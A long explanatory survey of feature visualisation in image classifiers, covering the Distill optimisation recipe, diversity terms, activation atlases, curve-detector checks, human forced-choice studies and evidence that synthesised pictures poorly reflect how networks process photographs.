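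In photographs, a wave's strength falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency. If s falls in the same way, the values of z for a typical photograph are about equally large at every frequency. In this sense, the article scales all frequencies to have equal energy.

Plain gradient ascent applies the scale twice. If s = 1/4 for some wave, changing its z has a quarter of the usual effect on the image, so the gradient for z is a quarter as large. The step in z is then also a quarter as large, and its effect on the image is scaled by 1/4 again, so the wave grows only 1/16 as fast.

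An example with two variables shows what this changes. Suppose the search can adjust only the strength a of a coarse pattern and the strength b of a fine one, with activation

f(a, b) = a² + b² − ½(a⁴ + b⁴) − 2a²b²

For non-negative strengths, f has two peaks, both of height 0.5. One has only the coarse pattern (a = 1, b = 0) and the other only the fine one (a = 0, b = 1). Both searches below start at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 and use a step size of 0.1. At that starting point, the slope is 0.182 in a and 0.376 in b. The second search replaces b with v/4 and adjusts v.

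| Search over | Start (a, b) | After one step | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.118, 0.238) | (0, 1) |
| a and v | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.118, 0.202) | (1, 0) |

Every image has the same activation in both searches, so the peaks are in the same places. But the first search strengthens the fine pattern faster and ends on the fine peak, while the second gives the coarse pattern time to become stronger than the fine one. If f had only one peak, both searches would reach it, but by different routes.

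Colours need a similar correction, because red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The group measured this correlation in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a matrix C whose product with its own transpose equals the measured covariance. Suppose an image has two channels, red and green, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then C has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a plain gradient step changes the colours in proportion to the covariance matrix times the pixel gradient. A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both channels, becomes (1.8, 1.8), while (1, −1), which adds red and removes green, becomes (0.2, −0.2). The search therefore changes brightness nine times as fast as the balance between red and green, so lurid colours take much longer to build up.

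### Faster, or also regularised?

The article leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it may be reaching the same place very slowly. But when the researchers turned off every other regulariser, preconditioning still seemed to reduce fine patterns. They cautioned that fair comparisons are difficult because each version needs its own settings.

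*Feature Visualization* makes a more confident claim in its abstract, that optimisation problems with standard solutions had often limited earlier pictures. If so, some of the noise in those pictures came from poor optimisation and not from patterns the network uses.

Soft colours and large smooth shapes in a finished picture are weak evidence about the unit, even though the objective contains no penalty that favours them. The search stops after a fixed number of steps, before it has converged, so the picture depends on the route the search takes. The frequency scale and the colour matrix influence that route, and both come from the statistics of photographs.

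The choice of optimiser matters too. The recipe uses Adam, which divides each variable's average gradient by its typical size, so every variable moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. On raw pixels, this makes Adam's first step essentially the fast gradient sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues. *Feature Visualization* reports that such steps increase high frequencies. When Adam optimises z instead, it still moves each number by about the same amount, but the scale s makes the resulting change small for fine patterns.

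### The recipe

The article combines these coordinates with random transformations of the image. The procedure for one picture is:

1. Give every entry of z a small random value.
2. Compute the image x from z.
3. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
4. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
5. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
6. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
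7. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
8. Crop off the padding.
9. Run the result through the network, compute the objective, and follow the gradient back to z.
10. Update z using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.

Steps 2 to 10 run 2,560 times, with new random transformations each time. The final picture is the image computed from the last z.

Rotation and scaling add to the effect of the jitter that DeepDream already used. A 5-degree rotation moves a point almost 9 pixels if it lies 100 pixels from the centre. This is enough to misalign stripes one pixel wide, but it hardly changes a shape 50 pixels wide.

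The researchers published their code as Lucid, a TensorFlow library. Google Research announced it in a March 2018 blog post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucent adapts Lucid for PyTorch, another widely used framework, and can produce a picture of a GoogLeNet channel in a few lines of code. According to its guide, which uses an image 128 pixels wide, searching over raw colour values tends to leave grainy patterns. Lucent also passes the values through a sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. This prevents the negative brightness of the toy example at the start and limits the contrast, so the search needs no separate limit on the norm. Lucent's developers still describe it as pre-alpha software, though the software index Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the code in March 2025.

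*Feature visualisation More!*, a blog post with its own implementation, changes some of the details. It finds the colour matrix by principal component analysis of the CIFAR-10 photographs instead of by Cholesky decomposition, and draws the starting values of z with a standard deviation of 0.1.

A much simpler search is sometimes enough. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a student project from 2021, used raw pixels and no random transformations. It divided the gradient by its standard deviation, took steps of size 0.1 along it, and clipped the pixel values to their allowed range. Ten steps from noise on a channel of VGG19 produced something that looked like a feature. For another channel in the same layer, the result was clearly recognisable as the one in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such pictures. This is a single comparison in a network that tends to give good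 pictures, so it does not show how often the full method is necessary.

### Making the pictures differ

Nguyen and colleagues had produced several pictures of one unit by starting the search from different images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimised several pictures together, with an objective that rewarded differences between them.

They measured the difference with Gram matrices, which they borrowed from style transfer, a technique for repainting one image in the style of another. For one picture, the entry for channels i and j is

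G_ij = Σ_xy h[x, y, i] · h[x, y, j]

which is large when the two channels are strongly active in the same places. Writing vec(G_a) for the entries of picture a's Gram matrix in a single list, the diversity term is

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a)·vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The search maximises C together with the ordinary objective, so it lowers the similarity between pictures.

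The table shows how this works for a layer with two channels and two positions. Each pair gives the activations of the first and second channels.

| Picture | Left position | Right position | Gram matrix (rows) | Similarity to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 0 / 0 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 0 / 0 0 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 1 / 1 1 | 0.5 |
| D | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 0 / 0 4 | 0 |

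Picture B contains the same pattern as A in a different place, and the term treats the two as identical. Rearranging a picture therefore does not improve the term's value, so the search has to change the mixture of features.

Unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. Without it, the picture had eyes and only downward-curving edges, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With it, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all of them showed fur. The photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responds mostly to fur texture. They included one of a spoon with a texture and colour like a dog's coat.

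A dog's head does excite the unit, as the first picture showed, but not everything in that picture is necessary. In this case the authors used the diverse pictures to form a better hypothesis and photographs to test it, judging both sets of images by eye.

In the same layer, diverse pictures of unit 97 showed four different curved shapes, and those of a unit in mixed5a showed several types of ball. However, the diversity term can also add unrelated features, such as eyes, or divide things up in unnatural ways. The pictures of balls did not separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls, though a person might have preferred that. The article suggests that methods based on real photographs, like that of Wei and colleagues, may separate such cases more naturally. An eye that appears in only one of several diverse pictures might therefore be something the unit detects or a by-product of the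 term, and the way to find out is again to look at photographs.

### Attaching pictures to a particular decision

The 2017 article concludes that feature visualisation "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself, and recommends combining it with other tools. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues tried such a combination on individual photographs in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Distill, 2018).

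They built what they called a semantic dictionary by taking the activations at one position in a photograph, ranking the channels by activation, and showing each channel's synthesised picture in place of its number. For a photograph of a labrador, the list might include pictures that suggest floppy ears, a snout and fur. They preferred pictures to words because a word can lose detail. GoogLeNet, for instance, has several channels that seem to respond to floppy ears of slightly different length or droopiness.

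To estimate how much each channel mattered to the classification, they multiplied its activation by the slope of the class logit:

effect of channel z on class c ≈ h_z · ∂S_c/∂h_z

If an ear channel has an activation of 4 and the slope of the "labrador" logit with respect to that channel is 0.5, the channel adds about 2 to the logit. This linear approximation becomes less reliable when more nonlinear layers lie between the channel and the logit. Strided pooling layers also caused problems here, so the researchers smoothed the gradient by dividing it among each window's inputs in proportion to their activations.

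Hundreds of channels are too many to inspect for every photograph, so the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to combine channels and positions into a few groups, and made a picture for each group. The groups apply only to the photograph they come from.

All of this assumes that a channel means much the same thing in different photographs and that its picture shows that meaning accurately. The article acknowledges this and notes in support that the pictures were made without a generator, that photographs were examined across the whole range of activations, and that the diversity term was used to look for other meanings. It also acknowledges that many channels have no clean meaning. If the picture of an ear channel is misleading, every explanation that includes the channel will be misleading too, and the arithmetic will not reveal the error.

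### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of a whole layer instead of one unit or photograph. They ran a million training images through GoogLeNet and recorded the list of activations at one random position in each. They mapped these lists with UMAP, which places similar lists close together on a flat map, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the lists and synthesised a picture of the average.

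For an average v, the usual search would maximise the dot product h·v, where h is the list of activations at a position in the synthesised image. The atlas uses

(h·v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

which is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. For example, take v = (1, 0). The activations (3, 4) have a larger dot product with v than (2, 0) does, at 3 against 2, but they point in a rather different direction. With n = 1, the scores are 1.8 and 2, so the search prefers the better match to the stronger response.

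In the atlas of layer mixed4c, animal heads merge into fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and water. The cells that show people vary little in skin colour, which the researchers suspect reflects the training photographs.

They then used atlases to look for mistakes by comparing the cells that favour one class with those that favour a similar one. A cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to represent a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. They predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would push the classification towards "great white shark". A small baseball changed the classification to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

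The researchers repeated the test with ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended wrong class in about two photographs out of five, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover part of the object. These results are much better evidence than a plausible picture, because the prediction could have failed on real photographs.

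The test does not give a general success rate for the pictures, because the researchers selected the patches, used a single network, and reported that many comparisons and cells do not produce an effective patch. They also had each cell's estimated effect on the classes, so the synthesised picture was only part of the evidence. Patches optimised to fool a network work far more reliably.

An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sample, and it does not show how units combine. The size of the grid can also hide features. If a cell contains two quite different lists of activations, its picture shows their average, which perhaps no photograph produces.

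### Testing a picture: curve detectors

The Circuits articles on Distill, which study how GoogLeNet's units connect to one another, contain the most thorough check of a synthesised picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the project and chose curve detectors as a test case. These units in layer mixed3b respond to curved lines or boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each unit responds to a different orientation.

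In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten curve-detecting units. Activation maximisation always produced curves, even with the diversity term. But the researchers noted that the strongest possible stimulus might not represent a unit's ordinary behaviour. A unit might also respond weakly to something quite different, which an image of its strongest stimulus would not show.

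They therefore sampled photographs across the whole range of activations for one unit, number 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most strongly contained curves like the one in the synthesised picture. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Activations near zero, measured before the nonlinear function, mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

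Without seeing the activations, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The categories separated cleanly by activation. The researchers then used the share of each category at each level of activation to estimate how the categories are distributed across ImageNet. Strong activations are very rare in ImageNet, and by this estimate most curves activate the unit only weakly or not at all. The article attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves.

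To judge how much those rare strong activations matter, the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs. If 100 photographs give an activation of 1 and 10 give an activation of 10, both groups contribute 100 to the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. The researchers suggested that the rest came from labelling errors or from noisy images that wrongly activate the unit. When they visualised which earlier units had caused the activation, many supposedly unrelated photographs contained faint curves. This check is less independent than the others because it uses feature visualisation to confirm a claim about feature visualisation.

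Drawn curves gave the researchers more control. Simple line drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the data set, and the drawings that excited a detector most had the orientation and curvature of its synthesised picture. Colour and filling made little difference. When the researchers rotated photographs, one detector's response faded as the next one's grew. But barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so these units have a weakness similar to the one adversarial examples exploit.

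The weights provide a different kind of evidence. Olah and colleagues found that each detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. When they set the weights of a replacement by hand to follow this pattern, its responses closely resembled those of the originals. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined further how the network builds these detectors.

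The synthesised picture is therefore a good description of what these units do on photographs as well as at their maximum. That conclusion rests on several kinds of evidence that could have contradicted the picture, but it took months of work on ten units whose stimulus is simple and easy to draw. *Curve Detectors* adds that the researchers had understood the basics at first glance, and argues that a synthesised picture and dataset examples together are usually strong evidence of what a unit does. The curve detectors support this claim, but they can't show how often it would hold for the thousands of other units, particularly in later layers, where test images are harder to draw.

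### Units that resist a single picture

*Zoom In* also describes a case where a picture of one unit would not be enough. In layer mixed4c, one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equivalent unit and instead spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* interprets this as superposition. The example supports superposition in GoogLeNet more directly than the small artificial networks of Elhage and colleagues do, but it is a single case, found by inspecting weights.

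The 2017 article left open which directions to visualise when single units are unsuitable. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the same network, including mixed3b, where the autoencoder had eight times as many latents as the layer had units. At least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to help represent interpretable features. A confusing visualisation of a single neuron may therefore be accurate, because the neuron may make sense only in combination with others.

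## Experiments with people: do the pictures help anyone predict a unit's response? 2020 to 2024

Most of the evidence that synthesised pictures explain anything comes from researchers who looked at them, often knowing which unit each one showed. If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen only the picture should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. A group centred on the University of Tübingen tested this in a series of studies, starting with *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020).

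### The forced choice

Each trial concerns one unit, usually a channel, whose activation the researchers average over all image positions. The participant sees nine reference images that excite the unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that give it very low activations on the other. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle, one from each extreme. The participant picks the one they think excites the unit more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. They don't need to know what an activation is, because the researchers told lay participants that a computer program had "favourite images".

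Guessing on every trial gives an accuracy of 50%, so a participant can reach 80% by knowing the answer in only 60% of trials and guessing in the rest. More generally, a participant who knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the others has an accuracy of k + (1 − k)/2. This is a rough guide, since people can also be half sure.

The synthesised references came from the Distill method, applied to GoogLeNet with the diversity term. The researchers maximised the activation for one side and minimised it for the other. The natural references were dataset examples from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The queries were always photographs, even when the references were synthesised, because the researchers wanted to know how well the references explain a unit's behaviour on natural inputs.

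### Photographs beat synthesised pictures

Ten people with experience of convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 units. It also varied how many reference images people saw. The ranges in the table are two standard errors.

| Experiment and references | Synthesised | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- |
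| First, nine high and nine low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine high and nine low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one high only | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Without reference images, participants in the first experiment were close to chance. The synthesised pictures therefore helped a good deal, but accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with photographs, and people made more than twice as many mistakes with synthesised pictures. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and much more often highly confident.

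The margin grew to 19 points in the second experiment, entirely because people did worse with synthesised pictures. This experiment included lay people and had no hand-picked units, whereas the first had nine that looked easy to interpret. But the researchers found no significant effect of either expertise or hand-picking, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

The last row matters because articles often show a single synthesised picture per unit. With only one picture, people were right in 64% of trials, which is the score expected from knowing the answer in 28% of trials and guessing on the rest.

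Participants also rated how intuitive the synthesised pictures were as explanations of photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied greatly and averaged near zero. Some participants said the pictures were exhausting to understand. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when people chose correctly, so a right answer does not necessarily mean that anyone could say what the unit detects.

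Photographs may have helped participants choose correctly without helping them understand the unit. The reference photographs and the winning query came from the same extreme of the same collection, so they could share more than the feature that excites the unit. If a unit responds to feathers, nearly all of its top photographs will show birds, and a participant can choose correctly by looking for a bird without learning that the feathers matter. Borowski and her co-authors reply that explanations are mainly for natural inputs. That is a good reply if the goal is to predict activations, but it doesn't address the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them.

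### Testing the causal claim

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim by changing the queries. They made both queries from the same photograph, which strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet, by covering part of it with a plain square. One query had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw nine strongly activating references and chose the query that they thought would excite the unit more. In the feather example, both queries show the same bird, so participants have to know which part of it excites the unit, not just recognise a bird.

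The study covered 18 units. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with those from simple rules that use no references.

| References or rule | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine synthesised pictures | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthesised pictures | 66–67% |
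| Nine photographs, blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| Rule: choose the query that leaves the main object visible | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: choose the query whose square hides the less varied area | 63% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthesised pictures instead of 67%, and the paper reports only a range for the other three kinds of reference. Only the group without references differed statistically from the others. People who saw references of any kind scored about 7 points higher than people relying on common sense, and no more than 5 points higher than the best simple rules.

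Synthesised pictures did not help people more than photographs did here, although they should have if they isolate causes better. But photographs no longer had the clear lead they had in the 2020 experiments, as one would expect if part of that lead came from things that merely accompany the feature. The occlusion task may also have been so hard that it hid real differences. Each figure is uncertain by around 4 points, which makes the difference between two groups uncertain by nearly 6 points, so the study could easily have missed a small advantage for either kind of image.

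The squares were also rather large, each measuring 90 by 90 pixels, or about 16% of the image, so one would often cover a dog's eye together with much of its face. Someone who had learned from a synthesised picture that the unit responds to the eye alone would then do no better than someone who thought it responds to the whole face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely the squares can cover the relevant part of the image. They also found that people tended to do better when the unit's activations for the two queries differed more.

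### Larger and newer networks

The studies of 2020 and 2021 used only GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Larger networks might have units that are easier to understand, since they have more room to give each feature its own unit instead of storing features in superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The nine also included two vision transformers, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and two networks trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

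They returned to the 2020 task, which uses two uncovered photographs as queries, and tested 767 units with more than 1,900 crowd workers. After they discarded careless participants, 76,000 answers remained, about 30 for each unit and kind of reference.

Synthesised pictures made the comparison difficult because researchers had tuned the Distill settings for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted two settings for every unit:

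- The search ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the average size of the gradient no longer fell.
- The weight of the diversity term was the largest they could find for which the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph did.

They left out synthesised pictures for the transformers because the usual method did not produce coherent images, and they thought a published alternative relied on so much added noise that it was in effect a random search.

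People scored about 80% on all nine networks when they had photographs as references, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Scores were no higher for larger networks or those trained on more data, and were slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the transformers than for GoogLeNet. People scored higher with photographs than with synthesised pictures on every network where the researchers tested both.

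Engstrom and colleagues had found synthesised pictures much easier to recognise when they came from an adversarially trained network. In the 2023 study, this helped people predict activations. With synthesised pictures, people did significantly better on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. Even on this network, photographs helped far more.

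### Moving away from the extremes

The queries in these experiments were photographs with nearly the highest and lowest activations in the collection. For two networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained on the larger data set, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with the same references but less extreme queries. In the easiest of the new tests, the queries came from around the 99th percentile of activation. Only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would excite the unit more than such a query, so it is still far from typical.

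Even this change brought accuracy with synthesised pictures close to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test synthesised pictures. People who seemed to understand a unit had mostly learned to recognise the images that excite it most.

The researchers considered whether the test was unfair, since a unit might respond to one thing at its maximum and to something else at lower activations. References from the maximum would then not help anyone predict the lower responses. They found that the units' activations form a single hump that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the harder queries probably come from the same kind of behaviour. But a single hump does not rule out a mixture. A unit could respond to cats with activations between 2 and 10 and to cars with activations between 1 and 8, and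 the two ranges would merge. The references would then show mostly cats and would not help someone judge a car among the queries.

The curve detectors in the Circuits articles were more predictable, since even their weaker activations came mostly from curves. But the Circuits researchers chose those units for close study, while the 2023 study drew its units at random, so the curve detectors are probably more predictable than the average unit.

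### Replacing the participants

Testing people is expensive. Covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost around 25,000 US dollars, according to the 2023 paper. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a formula that solves the same task by comparing images.

The formula uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the high and low references, and q⁺ and q⁻ the high and low queries. Writing s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query and a set of references, the probability of a correct choice is

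p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and α controls how confident the formula is. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 tasks with different images.

Suppose the high query has an average similarity of 0.6 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, and the low query has 0.35 and 0.45. The expression in square brackets is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. The paper gives α = 0.16, fitted to human answers for 5% of the units. Multiplying the expression by 0.16 could never give a probability above 0.66, because the similarities lie between −1 and 1, yet the paper reports scores as high as 0.99. Presumably α is a divisor, so the example gives σ(0.4/0.16) = 0.92.

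There was reason to doubt that a score like this would match human judgement. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) had compared measures of explanation quality computed by machine with the results of experiments on people, and found that the automatic measures did not capture what matters to people. The 2024 paper therefore checked its score against people's answers in several ways:

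| Comparison with human accuracy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averages for each network, photographs as references | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Individual units, photographs as references | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New units, scored before people saw them | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Averages for each network, synthesised references | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The result in the second row is close to the best possible. Each unit's human score is based on only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that this noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a Pearson correlation of about 0.82. The third row reports the hardest test. The researchers used the score to pick the untested units predicted to be the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two networks, then tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be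 hardest. The paper gives only whole-network averages for synthesised pictures, so it is less clear how well the score would rank them individually.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. GoogLeNet scored highest. Researchers developed the Distill method and did most of the Circuits work on GoogLeNet, so their impressions of how interpretable units are may be too favourable for other networks. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. A first comparison of single units with latents from sparse autoencoders showed no systematic difference, but Colin and colleagues found in 2024 that people did better with directions learned by a different method.

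The paper also shows that a high score doesn't necessarily help explain how a network recognises anything. The researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training and found that its units scored above chance before it had learned anything. These untrained units depended heavily on colour, and a person can easily predict that a unit prefers blue photographs. The score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined while the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that early training produces simple detectors, such as ones for colour, and that harder-to-interpret features gradually replace them.

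### How far the result reaches

In the 2023 results, synthesised pictures did even worse with less extreme queries. This gives little support to defenders of feature visualisation who might object that the original task used only extreme activations. If anything, the 82% from the first experiment overstates how much the pictures explain about a unit's ordinary behaviour.

The use of novices doesn't seem to explain the result either. In 2020, experts did no better than lay people. Two of the researchers who designed the occlusion task answered all the trials themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. But these experts had only seconds for each unit and no access to the network. None of the four studies tests the kind of expertise that the Circuits researchers gained from studying the curve detectors.

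People usually look at synthesised pictures and dataset examples together, as *Feature Visualization* recommends. In the occlusion task, the group that saw five photographs and four synthesised pictures did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. This is some evidence against a benefit from combining them, but it comes only from a task where no kind of reference helped much. A mixed group in the 2020 task would be a better test, since photographs alone did so well there.

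The objection that all of these pictures came from one generation of methods is harder to dismiss. The 2023 study adjusted the settings for each unit but still used the underlying search from 2017. A newer method could produce more informative pictures, and VITAL, described in a later section, has its own user study. The 2026 study of vision transformers by Colin and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it didn't test synthesised images on their own. It would also help if other groups repeated the comparison, since Zimmermann and Brendel co-wrote all four studies.

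A forced-choice test also can't measure how useful a picture is for suggesting hypotheses. The dumbbells with arms attached and the baseball stitching in the activation atlas both led researchers to suspect a flaw in a network, and they confirmed the baseball flaw on photographs. One such surprising picture can be valuable even if most pictures are less informative than photographs. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to count the misleading suggestions as well as the successful ones. Studies in which people use pictures to look for trojans come closer to doing that.

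## Do the pictures show how natural images are processed? Geirhos et al., 2023 to 2024

The experiments with people showed that synthesised pictures are a limited guide to how a unit responds to photographs, but they didn't show why. People may misread the pictures, or the network may process a synthesised picture differently from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for differences inside the network, so their results don't depend on how well anyone interprets a picture. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2023, and three of its five authors had also worked on the experiments with people.

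### What counts as unreliable

Geirhos and his co-authors call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They also give a formula, which expresses the converse. Writing m(u) for the picture that method m produces for unit u, the method is unreliable if there are two units u and v for which

m(u) = m(v), although u and v behave differently

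The verbal definition describes a case where the same behaviour can have two different pictures, so a picture may have nothing to do with what the unit does. The formula describes the reverse case, where two units that behave differently have the same picture and a viewer can't tell which one they are looking at.

Read strictly, the formula makes almost any summary unreliable. A picture contains far less information than a full description of how a unit responds to every possible image, so some units that behave differently must share a picture. The same is true of a set of dataset examples. It is more useful to ask how different two units with the same picture can be.

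Geirhos and colleagues altered an Inception-V1 network (also called GoogLeNet) so that the pictures of its last-layer units were unrelated to how those units behaved on photographs. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, therefore can't rely on these pictures to reveal what a developer wants to hide, although Nguyen and colleagues had suggested in their 2019 survey that tests of AI applications should include feature visualisation.

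Most developers don't sabotage their networks, however, so the researchers also examined an ordinary one.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

If a synthesised "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units in the layers before the "cat" logit as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and his co-authors tested this on the last layer of an unaltered Inception-V1, where each unit represents a known class. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures for each with Lucent's implementation of the Distill method. They then recorded activations in 138 layers and sub-layers, both for these pictures and for validation photographs that the network classified correctly.

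For each layer, they calculated how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a synthesised picture of the same class

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. To calculate it, rank the units from most to least active for each image and let d be the difference between a unit's two ranks. For n units without ties, the correlation is

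ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows made-up activations for a layer of five units, with ranks in brackets. The last two rows compare each image with the first photograph.

| | Cat photo 1 | Cat photo 2 | Aeroplane photo | Synthesised "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | 8 (1) | 5 (2) | 4 (3) | 9 (4) |
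| Unit 2 | 6 (2) | 7 (1) | 3 (4) | 30 (2) |
| Unit 3 | 5 (3) | 4 (3) | 7 (1) | 40 (1) |
| Unit 4 | 2 (4) | 1 (5) | 6 (2) | 12 (3) |
| Unit 5 | 1 (5) | 2 (4) | 1 (5) | 3 (5) |
| Σd² | | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| ρ | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For the synthesised picture, the rank differences are 3, 0, 2, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The picture produces much larger activations than the photographs, as synthesised pictures usually do, but ρ depends only on the order of the activations.

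The researchers then rescaled each layer's result so that 1 stands for the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 for the average similarity between photographs of different classes:

path similarity = (ρ_picture − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

In the example, this gives (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17. The synthesised cat is only slightly more like the first cat photograph than the aeroplane is.

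Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used a sample. They averaged the results over the classes and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. They left out a few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, since rescaling would greatly magnify any noise. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion.

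Path similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A value of 0 means that a synthesised picture's activations are no closer to those of photographs of its own class than the activations of photographs from unrelated classes are. Geirhos and his co-authors would accept differences in the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges. But they expected the picture to match photographs in the middle and later layers, which the Distill article associates with parts of objects and more complex concepts. They concluded that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

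The rise towards the end is weak evidence that the pictures show how natural images are processed. The search maximises a class logit, so a successful picture is almost certain to resemble the class in the layers just before that logit. Fooling images can also produce a high class score.

### What a low score means

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the pictures fail the check because they are unlike the images the network was trained on. The researchers recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard models are roughly 10 to 15 points less accurate. NINCO contains only photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection still produced much more similar activations than a synthesised picture and an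 ImageNet photograph did.

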